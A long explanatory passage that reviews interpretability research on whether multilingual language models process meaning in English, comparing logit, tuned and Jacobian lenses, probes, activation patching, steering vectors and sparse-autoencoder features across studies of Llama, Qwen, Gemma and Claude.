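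The pattern differs again in models from China. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to Alibaba's Qwen-3, a Swallow model and CAT-Thinking, which writes its reasoning in Japanese. It tested them on science questions in English and Japanese, competition maths and programming problems, and counted how many of the top five tokens at each layer were English. Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking were similar until the last few layers, where English tokens became more common in Swallow and less common in CAT-Thinking.

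The experimenters inspected the tokens by hand and saw a lot of Chinese in Qwen-3 and Swallow. In CAT-Thinking, the tokens were mostly Japanese from the early layers on, even when the question was in English. This suggests that its Japanese reasoning is more than a translation made in the final layers. Chinese and Japanese share characters, so people can't always tell them apart by eye, and the count of English tokens doesn't show which other languages were present.

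The best numbers on Chinese come from *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026). Fan, Li and colleagues studied Qwen3-Omni, also from Alibaba, which takes in sound as well as text. They played it recordings of speech, music and other sounds, with written questions in English, and applied the lens at the positions where the model processes the sound. These positions come before the question, so the words found there can't have come from the answer options.

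Of the top words from layers 17 to 38 of the model's 48, taken at every sound position in 948 recordings, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. No other language had more than 4.3%. The same idea often appeared in several languages within one recording. For a music clip, the readings included "music", 音乐, "música", "Musik" and "musica".

The Chinese words seem to depend on the recording the model is processing, rather than coming up all the time. Fan and colleagues found that 音乐 (music) reached the top in 30% of the music recordings but only 6% of the others. Chinese words for birds were 9 to 20 times as common for birdsong as for other recordings. In the ten recordings they checked for unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella", these made up just 0.12% of the readings.

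This is hard to reconcile with hypothesis 4, since a model that processed English separately would not be expected to produce Chinese words for an English question. It also doesn't look like translation into English. Hypothesis 3 predicts a mix of languages, but this mix is far from even. English and Chinese together make up 91% of the readings, and they are probably also the two most common languages in Qwen3-Omni's training data. This looks more like LLM-jp, with shared concepts that lean towards two languages rather than one.

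There are reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages. They come from one model, at positions where it was taking in sound, whereas most of the other studies took their readings where the model was about to write a word. In the recordings that Fan and colleagues examined closely, only 4% to 30% of sound positions gave a readable trace of the right concept. And "English inputs" means only that the questions and any speech were in English, since sounds like birdsong aren't in any language.

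These studies cover only a small part of the models now in use. The largest they read with the logit lens are Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, both from 2024. They read the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, not the much more capable 27-billion one. Qian and Scherrer tested Qwen3.5-9B only by copying internal states from one run to another, without reading words from it. None of the studies read an open-weight model with several hundred billion parameters. Outside researchers can't use the lens on closed models such as Claude, because it requires access to the weights.

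## Do English words in the middle layers show that the model uses English?

An English word at the top of a logit-lens reading doesn't by itself show that the model uses English. The word can rank first just because its row in the unembedding matrix matches a language-neutral concept slightly better than the Chinese word's row does, as in the earlier comparison of "flower" and 花. Adding a coordinate for language to such a state can even make the model seem to translate from English into Chinese.

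### A neutral state that reads as English

Suppose a model's vectors had only three coordinates: (concept, language, other). The concept coordinate measures how strongly the vector represents a flower. The language coordinate is positive for English, negative for Chinese and zero for neither. The last coordinate holds everything else. A middle-layer state is (2, 0, 5), and the unembedding rows for two words are

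"flower" = (1.5, 1, 0)
花 = (1, −1, 0)

To get a word's score, we multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results:

"flower": 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3
花: 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + 5 × 0 = 2

Between these two words, softmax gives "flower" e³ / (e³ + e²) = 73% of the probability. Yet the state's language coordinate is exactly zero. "Flower" wins only because its row has the larger concept coordinate. The third coordinate is the biggest number in the state and has no effect on either score, which fits the low token energy that Wendler and colleagues measured in the middle of Llama 2. (The example leaves out the rescaling step. A large third coordinate would shrink both scores together, making the reading less confident, but the same word would win.)

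Now suppose later layers move the language coordinate to −1.5. The scores become 1.5 for the English word and 3.5 for 花, so 花 gets 88%. The concept coordinate is still 2, as it was all along, and the state was never English. Yet anyone reading the model layer by layer would see an English word give way to a Chinese one, just as in Llama 2, and might well call it translation.

For a state with concept value c and language value l, "flower" scores 0.5c + 2l higher than 花. When c = 2, "flower" has the higher score as long as l is above −0.5. A state with l = −0.3 is therefore still read as 60% English, even though its language value is slightly towards Chinese.

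The state (0, 0.5, 5) has no flower component, only a general lean towards English, and it also gives "flower" 73%. With a full vocabulary we could tell it apart from (2, 0, 5), because the lean towards English would also raise the scores of unrelated English words. Real models may have some of both. Wendler and colleagues saw a cluster of English words appear before the Chinese ones, and Qian and Scherrer saw English function words rise and fall in Gemma.

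The example proves only that a state can be read as English without being English. It can't show whether the rows of a real model differ in this way.

### Correcting for the layers in between

The logit lens also assumes that the coordinates mean the same thing in every layer, which may not be true. In the example, the "other" coordinate might encode that the answer should be in Chinese, which later layers turn into a shift toward Chinese on the language coordinate. The logit lens would not show this at all. Two newer lenses are meant to fix this problem by transforming the vector before applying the unembedding.

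The tuned lens learns a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, trained so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes it a poor test for a hidden English stage. When the answer is Chinese, the lens will tend to show Chinese in the middle layers, whether or not the model used English there.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer "red" to one of the paper's prompts, the model must first work out that the question is about Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the layers. Intermediate words such as "Mars", or "big" on a Chinese prompt, sometimes appeared in its list, but predictions of the output ranked above them. In the early layers, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens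 came from the constant vector, which is the same for every prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens instead, or J-lens for short. It measures what a state causes the model to write, on average, now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute a matrix

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

and then read a state h with

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at position t in layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. A very small change to h_ℓ,t changes the final vectors through the remaining layers. The derivative is a matrix that gives the rate at which each coordinate of h_final,t′ changes with each coordinate of h_ℓ,t. E is the average over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the logit lens.

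In the flower example, suppose each unit of the "other" coordinate moves the final language coordinate by −0.3 on average. The state's "other" coordinate is 5, so J_ℓ changes its language coordinate from 0 to −0.3 × 5 = −1.5. The J-lens then assigns 88% probability to 花, whereas the logit lens assigned 73% to "flower" for the same state.

This depends on the effect being general. If the "other" coordinate pushes the model towards Chinese only in translation prompts, its average effect over ordinary text will be close to zero, and the J-lens will show "flower" too. Gurnee and colleagues average deliberately, to separate what a state generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses that state in one prompt.

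The comparison of the lenses used six sets of prompts on which the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens was best at recovering this word on all six. Its margin over the logit lens was small on two sets and large on the other four, including the multilingual one. But in roughly the first third of the layers, its readings were mostly noise.

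The lens also works on models that outsiders can inspect. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reports a test on Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In that test, "spiders" topped the J-lens list in layers 22–24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

### Why English still has an advantage

The J-lens corrects for changes between layers, but its last step still applies the unembedding matrix. If that matrix's row for "flower" matches the concept better than its row for 花 does, the lens can show "flower" even when the model's internal state is language-neutral.

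The averaging may also tilt the J-lens towards English. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages from text resembling what models see in training. If most of that text was English, a representation of a flower would have made the model more likely to write "flower" in most passages and 花 in only a few. The average would then lean towards English even if the representation was not tied to any language. Computing one J-lens from English text and another from Chinese text would show how much this matters.

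Tokenization also favours English. Both lenses rank tokens, and common English words usually have a token each. A word split into pieces has no row of its own, and its first piece may begin dozens of unrelated words, so that piece's row can't match any one concept well. Llama 2 splits nearly all Estonian words this way, so if a state favoured an English word and its Estonian equivalent equally, we would probably see the English word and an unrecognisable fragment.

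The J-lens reads even English words poorly when they are long. It showed "photosynthesis" only as "phot", and it got sharply worse as the hidden word took up more tokens. It can also be unclear which language a fragment belongs to. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature that helps the model begin the French word "jeu" (game). The J-lens shows this feature's output as the letter j in Latin, Cyrillic, Japanese, Devanagari and Arabic scripts, which doesn't identify the word as French.

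Their partial remedy is the template lens. They asked Claude to write passages that stop just before a given word, then averaged the model's internal states at the stopping point to get a single vector for the whole word. This worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. The same method could produce a vector for an Estonian word, though the paper's examples are English words and composers' names. The template lens also has some of the tuned lens's tendency to jump ahead to the answer.

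### The Jacobian lens on other languages

Gurnee and colleagues' clearest example is a prompt that asks, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 (small). The model correctly answers 大 (big). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "opposite", then "big" and "bigger", and then the Chinese answer. The English word "Chinese" appeared as well. The logit lens showed much the same sequence, but "Chinese" appeared one layer later. The vectors for "big" and "bigger" influenced the answer, since replacing them with those for "long" and "longer" changed it to 长 (long).

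Gurnee and colleagues interpret this in two ways. They say it fits a shared representation aligned with English, and also that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" and keeps track of the language it should translate into. The example doesn't show which interpretation is right, because a model that translated into English would produce these words, and so would one that combined a language-neutral concept of bigness with a separate marker for Chinese, provided the English rows matched the concept best.

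*The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial, gives the French example "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). With the Jacobian lens, "season" and "summer" ranked in or near the top two around layers 16 and 17, while the logit lens ranked both 999th or lower. So a better lens doesn't always show less English. Both words translate words already in the prompt, so they look like an English version of the input rather than a step towards "automne". But this is a single prompt, chosen for display.

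Other languages appear too, even when the text is in English. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fraud" along with a Chinese character meaning "fake". During a safety audit, an AI investigator used the J-lens on a conversation in which a user wrote in English and the model replied in Russian. At the start of the user's message, the investigator found "only generic multilingual concept translations" and nothing specific to Russian.

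Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to individual features. For a feature that responds to the concept of water, the lens gave "water", "água", "eau", the Russian fragment "вод" and the Catalan "aigua". For another, it gave "love", "amor" and "ljub", the beginning of the word for love in several Slavic languages. These features look more like concepts shared across languages than English words. But they are selected examples, without a count by language like the one Schut and colleagues made with the logit lens.

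Any such count would depend on how it was done. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the J-lens in two ways to describe a direction inside a model. It ranks all tokens by how well they match the direction, and it also tries to rebuild the direction by adding together a few word vectors, none of them in negative amounts. In the flower example, ranking puts "flower" ahead of 花. But if we leave out the third coordinate and rebuild the state from the two words, we get

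(2, 0) = 0.8 × (1.5, 1) + 0.8 × (1, −1)

which has exactly as much Chinese as English. Ranking makes the neutral state look English, and rebuilding it makes it look evenly mixed. With tens of thousands of word vectors to choose from, the second method won't always be so neat. It picks words one by one and may never reach the Chinese one.

### Language in the vectors themselves

Researchers can test whether a text's language can be recovered from the model's vectors, instead of reading words. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers. They used 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. They averaged the token vectors in each sentence, then averaged all the sentences in each language to find that language's centre.

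If the middle layers held only meaning, a Spanish sentence should be about as close to the French centre as to the Spanish one. At layer 8, halfway through the model, 98% of the Spanish sentences and 99% of the Portuguese and French sentences were nearest to their own language's centre. The figures for the first and last layers were almost identical, although the three clusters overlapped a little more at layer 8 than at layer 16. Transcripts of TED talks gave similar results.

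They also trained a probe to tell about 200 languages apart, using 5,000 sentences from each. Its average F1 score was 0.91 at layer 1 and never fell below 0.88. F1 combines the share of a language's sentences that the probe identifies with the share of its guesses for that language that are correct. Differences in writing systems probably explain some of this performance. Thai, the only language in the set written in the Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 in every layer, while Hindi, which shares a script with several others, scored about 0.76. But Spanish and Portuguese both scored at least 0.93 in every layer, even though they share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary.

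So the middle layers of this model retain information about the input's language. Martins and Dunn make the stronger claim that language organises the vectors in every layer more than content does. The comparison with centres is weak evidence for that. Content largely averages out over 400,000 sentences, so a centre represents a language and no particular meaning. Measuring how close a sentence is to three such centres can't show whether it is even closer to its own translation.

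A probe's accuracy is also a poor measure of how much of a vector has to do with language. Suppose the concept coordinate varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 5, while the language coordinate is 0.5 for every French sentence and −0.5 for every Spanish one. Language then accounts for about 1% of the variance, but a probe could identify it perfectly. If a vector is simply the sum of a concept and a language, as Dumas and colleagues wrote it, translations share the concept and a probe can still find the language. Schut and colleagues also found their models' states consistent with separate representations of language and meaning. Martins and Dunn accept that concepts common to all languages may exist alongside the language signal.

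Their tests with ambiguous sentences are harder to interpret. They collected 70 strings that could be either Spanish or Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"), and concluded that the model tends to treat them as Spanish. But by their own count, 77% of the strings were nearer to the Portuguese centre at layer 8. At layer 16, about two thirds were nearest to the French centre, as were 97% of the strings they had made clearly Portuguese by adding context. In the last layer, centres computed from parliamentary speeches may not suit short news sentences. All of these results come from one small model, and larger ones may differ.

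### Measuring what languages share

The opposite approach is to measure how similar the vectors are across languages. The difficulty is that different measures can disagree completely about the same model. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four of them on 21 models from five families, using 1,012 sentences in ten languages:

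- CKA (centered kernel alignment) checks whether sentences that lie close together in one language also lie close together in another.
- ANC (average neuron-wise correlation) checks whether each coordinate of the vectors rises and falls on the same sentences in two languages.
- GMM dominance, written λ, simplifies the vectors, models where each language's tokens lie, and counts the tokens that fit another language better than their own.
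- ILO (interlingual local overlap) takes each token's five nearest neighbours and checks how often, and how widely, they come from other languages.

Much of the disagreement comes from anisotropy, which means that a model's vectors all point in roughly the same direction. If two unrelated sentences have the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3), their cosine similarity is 0.998, nearly the maximum of 1, because both have the same large first coordinate. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), which point in opposite directions. In the layers where Holmström and colleagues measured the most sharing, the average similarity of randomly chosen vectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. A high similarity between a French sentence and its English translation therefore means little unless we know how similar unrelated sentences are.

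Anisotropy affects λ most, because of the way it simplifies the vectors. It keeps only the directions in which they vary most, as many as it takes to cover 98% of the variance:

| Model | λ | ILO | Directions kept | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.67 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 3,477 | 0.41 |

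The transfer score is a model's average accuracy on five tasks in other languages after further training on those tasks in English only. OPT learned from mostly English text and scores poorly on every measure here. XGLM learned from 30 languages. According to λ, it shares as little across languages as OPT does, but its transfer score is much closer to BLOOM's and its ILO is slightly higher than BLOOM's. XGLM's variance is spread across well over a thousand directions, so there is no small set of directions in which λ could detect overlap between languages.

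The high values of λ are misleading too. For Qwen3-8B, λ keeps only two directions. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to tell the ten languages apart, using either those two directions or the ones λ discards. In the layers where λ was high, the probes did no better than chance on the two directions but reached 96–99% accuracy on the discarded ones, so the information about language had moved to the directions that λ leaves out.

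To see which measure says something useful about a model, they correlated each one with the transfer score and then tried to explain the correlation away:

| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Allowing for model size | Tasks on which it holds | Holds within model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | No (p = 0.40) |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | No (p = 0.056) |
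| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | No (p = 0.93) |

ANC does nearly as well as ILO except in the last column. Qwen3 models have higher ANC than OPT models and also transfer better, but the two families differ in training data, design and many other ways. To allow for this, Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores within each model family 10,000 times. If a measure only separates one family from another, it should fit the shuffled scores about as well as the real ones. ANC did, while ILO fitted the real scores better than nearly all the shuffled ones.

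ILO may do well partly because it is computed from individual tokens and their neighbours in the full vectors, so a model can't score highly just by concentrating its variance in two directions. Subtracting the mean vector changed ILO by only 0.003 on average, which suggests anisotropy wasn't inflating it.

Still, 21 models from five families is a small sample, and all ten languages have plenty of training text. Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO but don't claim to have validated it, and they can't say whether it would work for languages that are rare in the training data. ILO also gives English no special role, so a model that translated everything into English could score highly, as could one whose concepts favour no language. A high score is therefore evidence against separate processing, but it does little to decide between the other hypotheses.

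In Qwen3-8B, tokens from different languages are often close neighbours, but a probe can identify the language almost perfectly from the directions λ discards. Shared meaning and recoverable language identity can evidently coexist in one model, so finding either in the middle layers doesn't rule out the other.

### What the model can use

Finding information in a model with a probe or a lens doesn't prove that the model uses it. Researchers train a probe on labels they supply, and it may pick up information that no later layer uses. Anthropic compares such information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

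Gurnee and colleagues tested the difference by giving Claude Spanish passages that never mention their language. They asked Claude to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or check whether the passage switches languages partway through. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks. They then replaced the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" throughout the question.

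After the replacement, Claude named the language as French. It gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the country's old currency. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish, although the replacement should have made French look normal. Across eight passages, the answers that depended on naming or reasoning about the language changed on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected.

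So the same readable word affected some answers but had almost no effect on others. The model kept writing in Spanish, so it must have been using some other record of the language that the replacement didn't change. The signal that Martins and Dunn found in every layer of Llama might be such a record, but they didn't alter it to see what would happen, and they studied a different model.

A model can also use information that doesn't show up as a word. When Claude was given a passage with British spelling and asked for the next word, it chose "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions in the J-lens. The name appeared at several positions when Claude was asked directly for the dialect. If we had relied on the lens, we might have concluded that Claude had no information about the dialect until someone asked.

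Both kinds of mistake are possible when we look for English. The model may not have used "season" and "summer" in the French example, just as Claude did not use "Spanish" when it continued its passage, and we can't tell from the reading alone. There is stronger evidence that the model used "big" in the Chinese example, because the answer changed when Gurnee and colleagues replaced it.

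## What happens when researchers change the internal states?

Replacing "big" with "long" inside Claude was an intervention, an experiment in which researchers change an internal state partway through a run, let the remaining layers work as usual, and compare the output with what the model writes without the change. If no later layer uses the information in that state, the output stays the same.

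### Patching and steering

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these techniques, distinguishes finding the part of a model responsible for a behaviour from altering that part to change the behaviour. Researchers mostly use activation patching to find the part and steering vectors to alter it.

Activation patching needs two prompts, a source and a target. The experimenter runs the model on the source prompt and saves the vector at some position i′ after layer j. During a run on the target prompt, the saved vector overwrites the one at position i after the same layer:

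hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾(target) ← hᵢ′⁽ʲ⁾(source)

The later layers then finish the target run. Any information from the source prompt that affects the output must have been in the copied vector, in a form those layers could use.

Steering adds to a state instead of overwriting it:

h ← h + γv, where for example v = h(love) − h(hate)

The number γ sets the strength of the extra term. Because the residual stream is a running sum, later layers receive this term along with everything the earlier layers added.

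The subtraction matters when v comes from one language and the text is in another. Suppose a state really is the sum that Dumas and colleagues wrote down, z(concept) + z(language). Then an English steering vector is

(z(love) + z(English)) − (z(hate) + z(English)) = z(love) − z(hate)

The language cancels, so a vector made from Dutch text should be identical and should steer equally well.

A successful intervention shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but it doesn't necessarily show that they normally rely on it. A large γ can also push the vectors far outside their range in training, which may turn the output into gibberish.

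### Swapping a concept without its language

Dumas and colleagues patched Llama 2 7B on pairs of translation prompts like the "fleur" one. In one pair, the source prompt asks for the Italian for German "Buch" (book), and the target prompt asks for the Chinese for French "citron" (lemon). They copied the vector at the final quotation mark from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs:

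| Layer patched | Most likely answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, Chinese) | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, Italian) | Target prompt | Source prompt |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, Italian) | Source prompt | Source prompt |

Up to layer 11, the vector at the quotation mark holds nothing specific to the task, so overwriting it doesn't change the answer; attention in later layers can still retrieve everything from the target prompt. From layer 12 the vector contains the output language, and a few layers later it also contains the concept. The "limone" stage was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, perhaps because those models compute the language and the concept closer together.

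Wendler and colleagues found English words at the same position around the middle layers, where the vector probably already held the instruction to answer in Chinese. So finding "flower" there doesn't mean that the output language is still undecided.

The table is missing one combination, the source concept in the target language. To produce it, Dumas and colleagues patched at the word being translated. They copied the state for "Buch" onto "citron" at a given layer and all later ones, and the model answered 书 (book) with high probability when the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15. After layer 15, the model had already moved the relevant information from the word to the quotation mark.

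A model with a dedicated German-to-Chinese circuit could do this as well. So they took the states for "book" from five prompts, in which the word was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian, and patched in the average. English was not among the source languages or the output languages. If concept and language simply add up, the average is

z(book) + [z(German) + z(Dutch) + z(Chinese) + z(Spanish) + z(Russian)] / 5

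which still contains the whole concept. If concepts are tied to their languages, performance should drop.

Instead, the probability of 书 was higher with the five-language average than with the German state alone. Averaging over five different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the benefit came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Spanish "gato", for example, can mean a cat or a car jack, but German "Katze" means only the animal, so averaging would strengthen the meaning they share.

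One of the five source words was the Chinese for "book", which is also the correct answer, so copying may explain part of the improvement. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. It averaged states for a word in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish, put the average into a French prompt that asks for a definition, and compared the output with dictionary definitions. In tests of this kind, Llama 2 7B did about as well as when it was given the word normally, or slightly better. Averaging also improved translation in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

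These results are strong evidence against hypothesis 4, separate processing, at least for words like "book" and "lemon". They don't distinguish between the other three hypotheses. If the early layers had turned "Buch", "boek" and "libro" into English "book", the states would also agree, and their average would work just as well. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the shared concept lies closer to English. All the test words named things that can be drawn, and Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't try words like German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

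### Do English vectors steer better?

Schut and colleagues had used the logit lens to find many nouns and verbs in English, and they used steering to test for a lean towards English. For each of 72 words, they collected ten sentences and ten openings in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They made a topic vector, such as one for animals, from the sentences in one language. While the model continued an opening, they added this vector and a second one that pushed the output towards the required language. They counted steering as successful if the continuation contained the target word and the model didn't start repeating itself.

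English topic vectors generally worked better in the four models than vectors made in other languages, including the language of the output. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose these words in a space centred on English, not in a universal one.

But English vectors could also win in a space that favours no language, if they are simply less noisy. Let t be the neutral direction for a topic, with length 1, and let a vector made from language L be t plus an error:

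v_L = t + e_L

Suppose the error has length 0.3 for English and 0.6 for Dutch, at right angles to t and to each other. The cosine similarity between v_L and t is then

English: 1 / √(1 + 0.3²) = 0.96
Dutch: 1 / √(1 + 0.6²) = 0.86

The English vector points closer to the topic and should steer better, even when the output is Dutch. The similarity between the two vectors is 0.96 × 0.86, or about 0.82. Schut and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages, which also fits this account.

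There are good reasons to expect larger errors outside English. One is tokenization. This is the average number of tokens per target word:

| Model | English | French | German | Dutch | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-35B | 1.31 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.39 | 2.03 | 2.12 | 2.09 | 1.80 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1.31 | 2.11 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 3.52 |

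A model has to assemble a word from its pieces before it can work with the concept, and it has to do this more often in the other languages. Word forms also vary more in those languages. The English sentences for "beautiful" all use that word, while the French ones use "beau", "bel", "belle" and "magnifique", so the French vector is a blend of these. GPT-4o wrote the sentences and native speakers corrected them, but its English may have been more natural to start with.

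Adding more Dutch sentences might not fix the problem. Dumas and colleagues saw no improvement from averaging over more prompts in one pair of languages, but averaging across languages did help. This suggests that some of the error is the same every time a model reads a given language, so "noise" is a slightly misleading word for it. The model would have a language-neutral concept but reach it less accurately from Dutch than from English.

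A simple test would be to average the Dutch, French, German and Mandarin vectors. With four independent errors of length 0.6, the error in the average has length 0.6 / √4 = 0.3, the same as for English. If the average steered as well as the English vector, English would not be special. If English still won, even on words that are a single token in both languages, the case for an English-centred space would be much stronger. (Llama-3.1-70B has single tokens for 17 of the German words and 19 of the Dutch ones, so the comparison is possible.)

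Wu and colleagues found less of an advantage for English. They had Llama-3 continue 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese openings, and steered the sentiment of the continuations using the difference between the model's internal states for "Good" and "Bad". They also tried the same pair of words in the language of the text. The English pair worked about as well as the native pair, and sometimes better.

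The fluency scores are weak evidence that steering with English words disrupts fluency less. Unsteered Spanish text had a perplexity of 7.35 (lower means more fluent). Steering with Spanish words raised this to 10.54 in one direction and 7.98 in the other, while English words gave 8.75 and 7.35. But the steered scores varied by 1 to 2.4 points between runs, and in Chinese there was hardly any difference.

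Together, the steering results support the view that models have a shared space, which they reach more reliably from English. Schut and colleagues may be right that the space itself is centred on English, but the success of English vectors doesn't establish this.

### Halfway between two languages

Schut and colleagues also tested whether models store facts separately for each language. They took the state for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch and mixed them in proportion α. If each state is a fact plus a language, the mixture is

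α·h(Dutch prompt) + (1 − α)·h(English prompt) = h(Ottawa) + α·h(Dutch) + (1 − α)·h(English)

so the fact should survive at any α, and only the language of the answer should change. That is roughly what happened. Accuracy on the mixtures mostly lay between the accuracies for the two languages, including for pairs without English, such as Mandarin and German. "Ottawa" has the same spelling in English, Dutch, French and German, so the pairs with Mandarin are the stricter test.

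All four models were most likely to answer in English. Schut and colleagues count this as further evidence of an English-centred space, but the models may simply default to English when the output language is unclear, as it is when a state is halfway between two languages. Qian and Scherrer saw what looks like such a default in Gemma.

The same researchers looked for where the models store these facts. They added noise to the name of the country until the model lost the answer, then restored one clean state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The important layers were similar in every language. This is weaker evidence of a shared representation than the mixtures are, since two languages could use the same layers without using the same representation.

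### Numbers, code and a Chinese-dominant model

Wu and colleagues point out a weakness in their sentiment test. The vectors for "Good" and "Bad" may differ in much the same way as those for "Bueno" and "Malo" simply because word vectors in different languages tend to line up. They reduced the problem by using states from the middle of the model, and also tried inputs that look much less like English.

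Wu and colleagues tested a model on 846 sums such as "4=1+3". At the plus sign, they used a vector made from English number words to push the model's internal state from "three" towards "two". At the best strength, the model wrote answers such as "4=1+2+1" in more than 90% of cases, adding the "+1" needed to keep the sum correct. They take this addition as a sign that the intervention reached the model's reasoning. The "+1" may be weaker evidence than that, because the "2" becomes part of the model's input once it is written, and the model could use that input to complete the sum.

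In another test, adding a vector made from the English words "start" and "end" changed how Llama 2 called Python's range function. In up to 67% of 159 cases, the model wrote range(0, end) where it would otherwise have written range(end). Neither "start" nor "end" has to appear in the code, so the change can't be explained simply by the vector making the model more likely to write those words.

English was the language to use here because it dominates the Llama models' training text. Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese. On English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words, and only its final layers were closer to English ones. The middle layers of BLOOM, whose training text is more balanced, weren't clearly closer to any one language. Yet BLOOM's states were more alike for translations of the same sentence than for unrelated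 sentences. So a shared space doesn't seem to need a dominant language, although having one makes the space easier to read as words.

### Shared grammar

Nouns like "book" have obvious counterparts in other languages. Grammar is a harder case because languages differ in which distinctions they make and how they mark them. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared representations of grammar across 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B.

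They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream halfway through each model. This network learns to rebuild a vector x from a few features out of a large set:

x = b + Σ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ + ε

Each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is (zero for most features), b is a constant, and ε is the network's reconstruction error. They also trained a probe for each grammatical property in each language, such as plural in German. They then estimated how much each feature influenced each probe and kept the 32 most influential.

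Languages shared up to half of these features for the same property. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Different properties shared far fewer features, 13.9% on average. But masculine and singular shared 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both with a single ending.

Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the accuracy of probes on Llama-3 to 61%, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%. So the probes relied mostly on a small set of features common to many languages.

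This affects only the probes, which are not part of the model. To test whether the model uses the features, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they forced a single feature to a high value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely disturbed other properties. But some properties were hard to change, the researchers had to adjust the strength of the intervention for each language, and the forced values were often much larger than any the model produces itself. Some features with a strong effect on the probe also had little effect on what the model wrote.

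The gender features fit poorly with hypothesis 1. English marks gender on pronouns but not on ordinary nouns, so a literal translation into English would lose much of the gender information. Brinkmann and colleagues prefer to describe the model's common language as made up of concepts, though they expect those concepts to be biased towards how English handles them. Their autoencoders were trained on mostly English text, which may add to that bias.

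### Switching neurons off

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, changed the model's parameters instead of its states. They call one row or column of a parameter matrix a neuron, and count it as related to a language ℓ if switching it off noticeably changes the output for every sentence x in that language:

‖M(x) − M₋ₙ(x)‖ ≥ σ for every x in ℓ

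M(x) is the vector the model M produces for x, M₋ₙ(x) is the vector it produces without neuron n, and σ is a threshold. Testing neurons one at a time would take too long, so the researchers instead calculated how much each neuron changes the output of its own layer. They used 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and 1,000 sentences each in English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili.

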